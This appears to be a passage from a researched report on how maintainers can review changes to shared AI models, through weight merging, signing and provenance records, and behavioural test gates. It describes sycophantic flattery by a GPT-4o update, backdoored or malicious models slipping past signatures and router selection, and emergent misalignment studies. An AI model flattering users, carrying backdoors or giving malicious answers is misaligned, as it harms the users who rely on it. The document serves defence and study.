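When two branches have changed the same group, Git-Theta offers four choices: keep the current branch's version, take the other branch's, go back to their common ancestor's, or average the two branches' versions, which is the only choice that uses both contributions.

Suppose a weight is 1.00 in the official model. One contributor's training moves it to 1.20 and another's moves it to 0.90. The plain average is

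(1.20 + 0.90) / 2 = 1.05

This treats both values as equally important, although the weight may matter a great deal to the first contributor's task and hardly at all to the second's. Raffel and Michael Matena developed a method that takes a weighted average instead. It estimates importance by Fisher information, a measure of how much the model's output changes when that weight changes. If the importance is 3 in the first contributor's model and 1 in the second's, the merged value is

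(3 × 1.20 + 1 × 0.90) / (3 + 1) = 1.125

which is closer to the value from the model that depends on it more. The software repeats the calculation for every weight.

Neither calculation can fail, since two numbers always have an average, for example. But when two programmers edit the same line of code differently, Git stops, and a person has to decide what the line should be. Git-Theta asks the user to choose a merging rule, but the user chooses it without seeing what the merged model will do. Ordinary code can also merge cleanly and then misbehave, but its maintainers can at least read the result.

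Averaging two good models can produce a bad one. For example, a simple model might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. It returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1, and also if both are −1, because the minus signs cancel. Averaging these two versions makes both weights 0, so the merged model returns 0 for every input.

Large models that start from the same weights and train briefly often stay close enough for averaging to work, but they drift apart with more training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started from a model with 7 billion weights that scored 31.3 on average across seven categories of tests. They trained separate versions for math, code, tool use and safety, then averaged them, and the merged model scored 36.9. They also averaged versions that had gone through mid-training, an extra stage of training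 on large amounts of specialized text. The averaging again ran without problems, but the merged model scored 6.5 and barely functioned.

Any test suite would expose a collapse like that, but damage to one narrow skill is easier to miss. Contributions that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined.

### Whether communities form around models

Better tools would not help much if nobody wanted to contribute. Choksi and colleagues found that only 8.5% of Hugging Face models had any comments or pull requests, and that even those averaged fewer than two participants over a model's life. Popular open-source programs tend to last longer than obscure ones, but on Hugging Face the communities with more than 100 contributors consistently showed moderate to strong declines. Their members stayed interested in open models but moved on to each new release, and total comments were 769% higher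 in the last three months of the study than in the first three.

Choksi and colleagues think the difference comes from what people share. Anyone who can edit text can offer a change to a program, whereas a useful change to a model may need expensive training. Developers revise a program continually, but a model is the finished output of a training run. The researchers also found that the people around a model are mostly users rather than developers. One discussion of Meta's Llama 3, with 53 responses, was about rejected requests to download it. On OpenAI's speech model Whisper, one Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments, many of them technical support.

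Choksi and colleagues doubt that forking can settle disputes as it does in CLAMP. Dissenters have leverage over a software project because they may take its community with them when they fork it. A model's community will usually have left for a newer model before dissenters can organize a fork. Choksi and colleagues compare this turnover to a software project suffering a hostile fork every 50 days.

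Kandpal and colleagues suspected instead that people rarely build models together largely because their tools can't merge contributions. They observed that Hugging Face tracked each model file as a single unit. The Hugging Face data can't settle whether they were right, since a site without merging tools would look much the same whether its users were unwilling or unable to collaborate. Git-Theta had been available for over a year when the data ended in December 2024, with no obvious effect, but that is weak evidence against their explanation because Git-Theta is a separate tool that Hugging Face, the main hub, doesn't use. Some collaboration also happens elsewhere, such as in EleutherAI's community, which mostly meets on the chat service Discord.

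Still, tools address only part of the objection. Git-Theta reduces the storage and bandwidth needed for a small change, but somebody has to pay for the training, and the maintainer can't read the result.

### Projects that take in outside parts

Raffel also suggested modular design, which gives each contributor a separate part of the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that selects which experts process each fragment of text. Updates to different experts don't conflict.

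*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) used this design for organizations that can't share their data. Each organization takes the same public model, keeps its weights frozen, and trains one new expert alongside it on private data. Because every expert has learned to work with the same frozen model, the project can combine them without training them together. Each expert has its own row of numbers in the router, so the project can remove an expert by deleting its weights and its row.

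The combined model, with experts for math, code and educational text, averaged 47.8 on a set of standard tests, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone and 39.6 for plain averaging of separately trained models. A model trained on all the data at once, with about twice the computation, scored 51.5. In a larger version, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks. Ali Farhadi, who heads the research institute behind the project, said that a data owner could opt out "without any major damage" (Ai2 newsletter, 2025). A maintainer could use the same mechanism to remove a contribution that turned out to be bad.

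But Shi and colleagues haven't had to reject any contributions to FlexOlmo, because they trained the expert modules themselves, mostly on public data that stood in for private data. They describe no procedure for judging a module submitted by a stranger.

Morrison and colleagues extended the design to later stages of training, with mixed results for backward compatibility. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed every other category's score by less than 2. But the model with the full set of experts scored 38.7 on chat, down from the original model's 48.9, even though its overall score rose from 31.3 to 49.1. By Raffel's standard, it is not backward compatible for anyone who used the original for chat. The experts were also less separate than in FlexOlmo. Keeping all the shared layers frozen gave poor results, so they let each expert's training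 alter some of those layers and then averaged the altered versions. Deleting an expert would leave its influence in the averaged layers unless the maintainers redid the average without it.

For *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 236 outside researchers for models, received 61, ran them all on a set of test questions and kept the best 32. The best systems made by combining these models outperformed Llama 3.1 405B by an average of 17.15%, although Llama has more than twice as many weights as the 32 models together.

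Their own results cast doubt on that way of choosing. A model's individual score was not consistently related to how much it helped the combined system (the correlation was below 0.18 in every setting). Feng and colleagues also included two deliberately malicious models in a group of eight. One method had a language model read the contributors' descriptions of their models and choose one model for each question. This method sent most questions to a malicious model, and its accuracy fell by up to 73%. Methods that used all the models' answers showed no comparable drop. The researchers recommend judging candidates by what they add to the group and screening them for safety. Contributors can withdraw their models, but the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves and say they built no collective governance.

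A project can also admit outside work without vouching for it. Google's TensorFlow Model Garden, a collection of models, once had a single official branch for everyone. It now has separate branches for official, research and community models, according to *AI Exchange Platforms* (2025).

Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, comes closest to Raffel's automatic gate. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* how anyone with enough computing power could join its training and submit weight updates. A program called a validator tested a sample of the updates by measuring the model's loss, or how badly it predicts text, before and after applying them. It favored the updates that reduced the loss the most. Each participant had assigned training data, and the validator penalized any update that helped more on other data than on the assigned data, a sign that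 the participant had copied someone else's work. The software scaled updates by their typical size so that no participant could dominate the average.

This gate worked well enough that the resulting model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's older Llama 2 70B. But the gate measures only how well the model predicts text, so an update could reduce the loss on the sampled text and still change how the model responds to some rare requests.

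Agora is a system for training models over the internet. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used it to train a model with 8.6 billion weights on 330 contributors' machines over 40 days. A component called the Authorizer admitted a machine only after verifying the software package it was running. Contributors supplied computing power but had no say in what the model learned, so the Authorizer could check their software instead of reviewing proposed changes to the model.

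## Second view: verify who made a change and how

Many security engineers would extend the approach of Agora's Authorizer to every change to a shared model, because people can check where a file came from even when they can't read it. Mihai Maruseac leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. On the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Maruseac says models are so large that "nobody is going to inspect the models anyway".

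Engineers who take this view want each change to have a known author, approval by a second person, a controlled build and a signature. In a controlled build, a fixed and recorded process produces the file, so the result doesn't depend on what is on the contributor's computer. The signature lets users confirm that they have the file the publisher released.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes verification in terms of signed claims. A publisher can sign a claim about a model's contents (the files have these fingerprints), its history (this process made it from these inputs) or its properties (it got this score on this test). Users decide whose claims to believe, and can stop believing a publisher who makes a false one. This spares them from having to understand the weights, but it depends on their trusting the right people.

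### How model signing works

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), published that June, describes the standard behind it. Suppose a publisher uses the software to sign the 8-billion-parameter chat model after the Portuguese update.

The software first computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every file, including the weights, settings and chat template. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and any change to the file gives a very different number. For example, the hash of `hello` begins 2cf24dba and the hash of `Hello` begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

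The software then lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. Because the publisher signs the whole list, an attacker can't combine the new weights with an old, faulty template. Hashing the files separately lets several processors share the work, and a user who needs only some of the files can check just those.

Next, the publisher signs the manifest. Traditionally, the publisher signs with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key that the publisher gives out. But anyone who steals the private key can sign anything in the publisher's name. With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the publisher doesn't have to keep such a key. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as a company's login system, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a newly made key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of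 ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.

Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a list that anyone can inspect. The log's hash depends on every entry, so the operator can't secretly delete or alter an old one. Publishers who sign with their own keys can skip this step.

After a download, the user's software checks that the signature matches the manifest and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes the files again and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. With Sigstore, it also checks the log entry, which shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so the check still works long after the certificate has expired.

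Users have to know which signer to expect. IBM signs its Granite models as Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and its *Signature verification* includes that address in the command users run. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, complains that newer signing tools have given up on the problem of distributing public keys, which the older system PGP at least tried to solve. If Mithril had signed PoisonGPT, anyone who copied the expected signer from the fake "EleuterAI" page could have verified the model successfully.

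### One changed byte, and a harmful model that passes

Suppose someone breaks into the hub and changes one of the signed chat model's roughly 16 billion bytes. The changed file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so verification fails. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the signature would no longer be valid, and creating a new signature would require the publisher's key or login.

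In July 2026, an attacker using autonomous AI agents got into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and obtained several of its services' credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. If a publisher had signed a model before uploading it, users could confirm that it hadn't been altered since it was signed, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

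Now suppose nobody tampers with the files, but the Portuguese update has made the model give dangerous answers about drug doses. The publisher signs it without knowing this. Every hash matches and the signature is valid, so the model passes verification. It would also pass if an employee had planted a backdoor before the signing. Similarly, the malicious xz archives had a valid signature from an authorized maintainer, and pull requests from the hijacked conversion bot would have come from its genuine account.

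The main objection to relying on signatures is that they establish who released a model but not what it does. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts this and advises publishers to test their models as well. A publisher can add a signed test score, but the score reflects only what the test covered.

Signing earlier would catch some tampering by insiders. The Coalition recommends signing as soon as training ends, because someone could alter the model between training and publication. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy from which training later resumed. If only the finished model had been signed, its signature would have been valid despite the corruption, but the training system could have detected the change by signing each checkpoint and verifying the signature before resuming.

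### Records of how a file was made

A maintainer reviewing the Portuguese update would also want to know how the contributor produced it. The in-toto framework provides a standard format for signed statements about the steps in making software. Each statement, or attestation, identifies a file by its hash and contains a claim about that file. An OMS manifest is an in-toto statement with the hashes as the claim.

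SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what such statements should contain and ranks projects by how well they protect the process. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes a SLSA build record as containing the identity of who or what ran the build, the instructions, parameters and environment variables, and a hash of every input. Google (2023) proposed treating training as a build too, since it turns inputs into a finished file.

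For the Portuguese update, the record would include the settings and the hashes of the base model, training data and training script. The maintainer could then confirm that the contributor started from the official model rather than an altered copy. This works only if the record is written by a build service that the contributor doesn't control, because otherwise the maintainer would have to trust the contributor's own account. In the xz case, a release built this way from the public repository would not have contained Jia Tan's extra script.

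An AI bill of materials lists what went into an AI system. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record the system's models, datasets, software frameworks and settings, and where they came from. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, objects that both formats describe a model's ancestry without any cryptographic check. A publisher could leave out an embarrassing dataset or list one it never used. One tool, kBs-aibom, at least marks which entries somebody declared, which it inferred and which it could not resolve, according to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026). The same paper warns against taking any of these records as proof that a system is safe.

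OMS doesn't yet handle this wider set of claims well. The current format allows one claim per file, so a model that has gone through many steps could come with tens of signature files. Version 1.1 of the software, released around October 2025, added support for hardware security keys, and Maruseac said in July 2026 that version 1.2 would follow soon. Version 2 is meant to combine these files, but its developers haven't settled on a format. One proposal puts each claim on its own line, and Maruseac worries that someone could delete a line, such as one with a bad test score.

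### How many publishers sign

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog, NGC, since March 2025 (*NVIDIA's Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*). Google's model hub, Kaggle, has a prototype that signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity on the site (OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore*, 2025). This takes no effort from publishers, but it protects users less if someone breaks into the hub, because the hub handles the files before it signs them.

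Elsewhere, model signing is at an earlier stage. IBM calls its signatures experimental, and Red Hat's *Release Notes* list AI model signing as a technology preview. The abstract of a talk at an October OpenSSF (2026) event still describes AI models as outside the established frameworks, including SLSA and in-toto.

The best figures for Hugging Face are from 2023 and concern an older method, in which contributors sign each change with a PGP key. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared it with three sites that distribute ordinary software:

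| Site | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Discouraged, then removed in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | None | 0.06% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, contributors had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes, and the site marked only 296 of those signatures as verified. The researchers couldn't find out why the rest failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys. They found no increase in signing after well-known attacks and new government guidance. A site's own rules made far more difference, which suggests that model signing will stay uncommon on Hugging Face unless the site requires it or does it automatically.

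Since June 2026, automated build systems have been able to publish models to Hugging Face under their own identity, without a stored password or token (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). PyPI introduced a similar arrangement earlier and reports that about 45,000 projects had set it up by November 2025 (PyPI, 2025). Publishing this way removes one kind of long-lived credential that an attacker could steal, but users who download a model still need a signature to check its files.

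### Most people run a compressed copy

Signing a model's original weights does little for the many users who download compressed GGUF copies, often made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none gave an outsider enough information to repeat the compression and get an identical file. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, but the details of the software build were missing. This is partly because GGUF has no field for those details.

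The build of the compression program matters because different builds can round differently. The program divides the weights into blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. That tiny difference can lead the search to a different scale, so two honest people can get different files from the same weights.

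Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed more than most. Using only the information on the model cards, they matched one. When they also supplied the right compiler setting and the exact format of each table of weights, they matched seven on a standard PC processor. Publishers could easily include these few missing details. By comparison, independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian.

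Until publishers include it, a maintainer who repeats a compression and gets a different file can't tell whether an attacker or a compiler caused the difference. Asking the person who compressed the model to sign the copy doesn't solve this, because a dishonest person's signature on a backdoored copy would still be valid.

### Accountability, approval and recall

Supporters argue that good records are useful even though a signature doesn't establish what a model does. The records make it harder for an insider to act alone or unnoticed, and they help everyone respond faster when a model turns out to be harmful.

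Two-person approval is the main protection against a single insider. The system that holds the official version blocks a change from being merged until someone other than its author approves it. The approval has to apply to the exact hash the reviewer saw, or the author could replace the file afterwards. The rule must also apply to administrators and automated credentials, such as the token in the Amazon Q attack. An early draft of SLSA (*SLSA's Requirements*) required two-person review only at the highest of its four levels. SLSA (2025), version 1.2, added a separate track for how projects write, review and manage their source.

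Many model repositories initially fell far short of this. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that any member with write permission in a Hugging Face organization could change every model the organization owned. Since June 2026, companies on Hugging Face's enterprise plan have been able to create separate accounts for automated work, each with only the access it needs (Hugging Face, *Changelog*, 2026).

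A second reviewer can check that the file for release is the one the project tested, that the build record names the expected base model and data, and that the contributor's explanation fits the record. They can't read weights any better than the first reviewer, so if they approve the change because they trust the sender, their approval adds no protection. The two approvers also have to be different people. In the xz attack, several of the accounts supporting Jia Tan were probably invented.

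The transparency log helps when someone misuses a publisher's identity. Sigstore argues that a rogue employee can't release a model in the company's name without leaving a public entry. The log doesn't stop the employee from signing, so somebody at the company has to watch for unexpected entries. An entry also shows which account signed, but a thief may have been using that account. Some developers are uneasy about depending on one central log, but Josefsson doesn't see this as a major problem, because independent monitors and witnesses can check it.

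Records are probably most valuable after something has gone wrong. Suppose a maintainer discovers that a dataset of medical questions contains poisoned examples. GUAC, another OpenSSF project, can combine signed build records and list every model that used the dataset. Without such records, the maintainer would have to search model cards and ask publishers, many of whom may not know. Maruseac hopes GUAC will also generate AI bills of materials automatically.

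But GUAC can only find models whose makers recorded what they used. For a model with as many derivatives as Qwen, a recall would miss a lot of copies. The signature on a recalled model also remains valid, since the publisher did sign it, so users need another way to learn that they should stop using it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes checking signed training and release claims before a model goes into use, and an organization that does this could also check the model against a list of hashes of withdrawn models.

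### Pseudonymous contributors

Maintainers can treat an author as known without knowing their legal name. OMS accepts a bare key, and the tool's PyPI page shows how to create one with two commands. A pseudonymous contributor who signs everything with the same key can build a reputation, because maintainers can see that the person offering this update also made the last ten.

Sigstore's recommended method gives signers less privacy. The certificate contains the signer's identity, which is kept in a public log designed to prevent deletion. Someone who signs with a personal email address publishes that address next to a record of what they signed. This could seriously deter people whose employer or government would object to their work. They could create an address just for signing, or use a hub that signs under their username, as Kaggle's prototype does. Companies can use a role address, as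 IBM does, to keep employees' names out of the log.

Pseudonymous contributors are also harder to hold accountable. A contributor who loses the maintainers' trust can come back under another name, and a patient attacker may be willing to submit useful patches for two years to gain access. Requiring legal names would make it harder for attackers to gain access, but it would exclude honest contributors, and somebody would have to check identity documents.

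A project could instead accept pseudonymous work and require two established maintainers to approve and sign it, which would make them responsible for the change. This might add little difficulty for the contributor if the change is to a template, which the maintainers can read. But many maintainers would reasonably refuse to vouch for new weights, because they can't read them or identify the person who made them.

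## Third view: measure what the change does

A maintainer who can't interpret new weights or identify their author can still run the model. Some researchers think reviewers should judge a change by how the model behaves, because that is what users depend on. They propose that maintainers run the same tests on the old and new versions before any merge and refuse a change that does unacceptable damage.

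*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes such a gate for companies that use a model over the internet and don't control when its provider changes it. The paper cites an earlier finding that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. The proposed gate has written rules for what the model must do, tests grouped by type of risk, and thresholds that block an update until someone has reviewed it.

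A trial of the idea ran 25 programming prompts on seven of Anthropic's Claude models. Database and login code stayed mostly reliable across models, but tasks that required an exact output format often went wrong. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and others added explanations when the prompt had asked for code only. An overall score could have hidden this pattern. The trial shows that a team can build such a gate, but 25 prompts checked largely by hand can't show how many problems it would miss.

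### The steps of a gate

Suppose the maintainers of the 8-billion-parameter chat model want to test the Portuguese update. The contributor first states that the change is meant to improve answers in Portuguese. The maintainers then check whether those answers improved and whether anything else changed. Without a stated purpose, they couldn't tell an intended effect from a side effect.

Maintainers can also run every version on the same fixed set of public tests. This makes results comparable over time, and contributors can run the tests before submitting a change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small frozen set that covers the main uses and includes known failures. Maintainers would rerun it whenever the model or a prompt template changes. If an earlier version gave a dangerous drug dose, the question that led to it would stay in the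 set permanently.

The maintainers also keep some tests private so contributors can't train on them. If the Portuguese update does much better on the public questions than on similar private ones, the contributor may have trained on the public ones, perhaps by accident.

Maintainers then have to break the results down by language and user group. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of two open models in ten languages, run by government AI safety institutes and other public bodies, including those of Singapore, Japan and Kenya. Human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English. But on prompts designed to get around the safeguards, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean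 and Kiswahili. On privacy, English did worse than other languages. A maintainer therefore can't assume that a good result in English, or a good average, holds for everyone.

Safety filters have the same weakness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes filters that cover 17 and 119 languages but rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. *SingGuard* (2026) points out that some filters rarely flag harmful prompts in other languages and still have high accuracy. Accuracy counts harmless prompts too, so if 90 of 100 prompts are harmless, a filter that never blocks anything is 90% accurate.

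After the scripted tests, people talk to the new version freely and look for problems nobody has written a test for. It helps to have varied testers, because a nurse and a teenager would ask about overdoses in different words. The format of the question also matters, since *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can change between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The paper recommends testing both.

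Maintainers should set their thresholds before they see any results, because they may be tempted to excuse a narrow failure in a feature everybody wants. For a coding assistant, Chishti and colleagues suggest that more than 95% of database programs should pass their tests, every output should have the right format, and none should violate the security rules. They admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

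Finally, people read the answers that differ between the two versions. A new answer may be wrong, or just shorter. It may also be one that some users want and others don't, and no threshold can settle that disagreement.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Equal numbers of each cancel out in the average score, as in the earlier example of an update that corrected 40 answers and broke 40 others.

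Even retraining a model without trying to change it produces flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes two image-recognition models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one model with the other would cause new errors on about one image in 19 without improving overall accuracy.

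*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports the same problem in five updates to open language models within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, but the new models got some questions wrong that the old ones had answered correctly. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while Qwen3 named the howler monkey. On MBPP, a set of 500 short programming tasks, the old models solved 121 to 296 of the tasks the study counted, and the new models failed 17 to 40 of those.

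They also looked for a way to predict flips without knowing the right answers, which would let a maintainer skip much of the testing. They tried the new model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how much the two versions' outputs or internal activity differed. None worked best for every task and every update.

Published flip rates may not be comparable, because Yan and colleagues divide by all the items, while Sheng and Lu divide by only those the old version got right. If an old model solves 100 of 1,000 problems and the new one fails 30 of those 100, the flip rate is 3% by the first definition and 30% by the second.

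A maintainer who finds too many flips can ask the contributor to try again. Yan and colleagues trained the new model with a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, and gave extra weight to examples the old model had got right. This cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the overall error rate stayed near 30%.

### A filter that gets better and worse

Suppose a contributor offers a new version of a safety filter, and the maintainers test both versions on 2,000 harmful prompts. The old version misses 80 and the new one misses 70. The new version catches 55 prompts that the old one missed, but it also misses 45 that the old one caught, for a net improvement of 10. Both versions miss another 25.

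McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could easily be chance. It uses only the prompts on which the versions disagree, because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, the others carry no information about a difference. The statistic is

(55 − 45)² / (55 + 45) = 100 / 100 = 1.0

If the two versions had the same true error rate, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. A result of 1.0 is far below 3.84, so the maintainers haven't shown any overall improvement, though they haven't shown that the two versions are equally good either.

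Now suppose that 200 of the prompts are in one language, and that they include 40 of the 45 new misses and no new catches. The miss rate in that language has risen by 40/200, or 20 percentage points.

| Prompts | Number | Newly caught | Newly missed | Change in miss rate | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 55 | 45 | −0.5 points | 1.0 |
| One language | 200 | 0 | 40 | +20 points | 40.0 |
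| All other languages | 1,800 | 55 | 5 | −2.8 points | 41.7 |

The new filter is clearly better for most users and much worse for one group, and the two effects nearly cancel out in the total. A maintainer who looked only at the total might merge the change as a small, harmless gain.

Testing many languages separately risks false alarms, since one in 20 would look significant by chance even if nothing had changed. A common remedy, which *Signs of Struggle* (2025) uses, is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For 20 languages, this raises the threshold from 3.84 to about 9.1, still well below the result of 40.

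Each language also needs enough prompts. With only 20 in that language, the same 20-point rise would have been four new misses. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes the exact form of the test, which the maintainers should use for such small numbers. This form treats each disagreement as a coin toss, and four tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time, so the maintainers would probably have dismissed a serious problem as chance.

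Maintainers also need to run the same test on harmless prompts, because a filter can catch every harmful prompt by blocking everything. Suppose that of 2,000 harmless prompts, the old version wrongly blocks 60 and the new one 100, with 50 newly blocked and 10 newly allowed. The test statistic is (50 − 10)² / 60 = 26.7, so the filter has almost certainly become more restrictive.

How much this matters depends on the traffic. If a service receives a million harmless messages and 1,000 harmful ones a day, the new filter would catch about five more harmful messages and wrongly block about 20,000 more harmless ones. The maintainers should also break down the wrongful blocks by language, since the filter might be blocking ordinary conversation in a particular language.

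### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers and is not a shared model, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how a harmful change passed a check of the model's behavior.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

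The automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users' reactions. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researched related problems.

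Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said the updated model's behavior felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It released the update because users had reacted well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

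The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn users' approval and then judged it by that approval. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on that measure.

OpenAI completed the release on April 25, and by Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The maintainers of a downloadable model couldn't have withdrawn the update from everyone, which is one argument for releasing changes in stages.

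OpenAI said it would now treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measurement or testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

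These changes seem sensible, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If that happens often, a rule that lets unease block a launch would delay many good updates. A maintainer could ask uneasy testers for the prompts that bothered them, then run both versions on those prompts before deciding.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can cause damage in surprising places, which a review that tests only the stated purpose of a change would miss. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational caused the effect.

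Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the problem wasn't limited to code. They generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and then asked it 44 general questions. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

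Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. This matters for review because a careless contributor could easily submit a model trained on plausible but wrong advice in one field, without meaning to change its behavior in others.

It is less clear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, with secure code as a comparison. It trained each model twice with different random seeds, and only two models became significantly more misaligned both times. Both had more than 200 billion weights, and larger models were generally more susceptible.

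In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment. Ministral-3-14B was the worst affected, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. The choice of data may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Llama-3.1-70B became misaligned in only one of Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs with insecure code. But in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the similar Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. It isn't safe for a maintainer to skip the tests just because a model is small.

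The choice of questions also changes the result. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study reported a misalignment rate of about 20% on eight questions selected for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items covering eight behaviors, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They measured each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5.

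They then compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the usual eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. A gate with a single "misalignment" score would have passed the models trained on insecure code, which averaged zero on the eight questions even though their discrimination had risen by 0.18.

Harmless data can have side effects too. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on two benign datasets and got misaligned answers 4.5% and 5.9% of the time, similar to the 4.0% other researchers had reported for malicious code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers written by people. The lowest-rated answers caused more broad misalignment than the most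 upvoted ones, but even those caused some. These results make it harder to attribute misalignment to malicious content and give maintainers a reason to test updates whose training data looks innocent.

Reviewers who have the training data could start their open-ended testing with prompts similar to it and work outward. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test prompt was to the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data (the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73).

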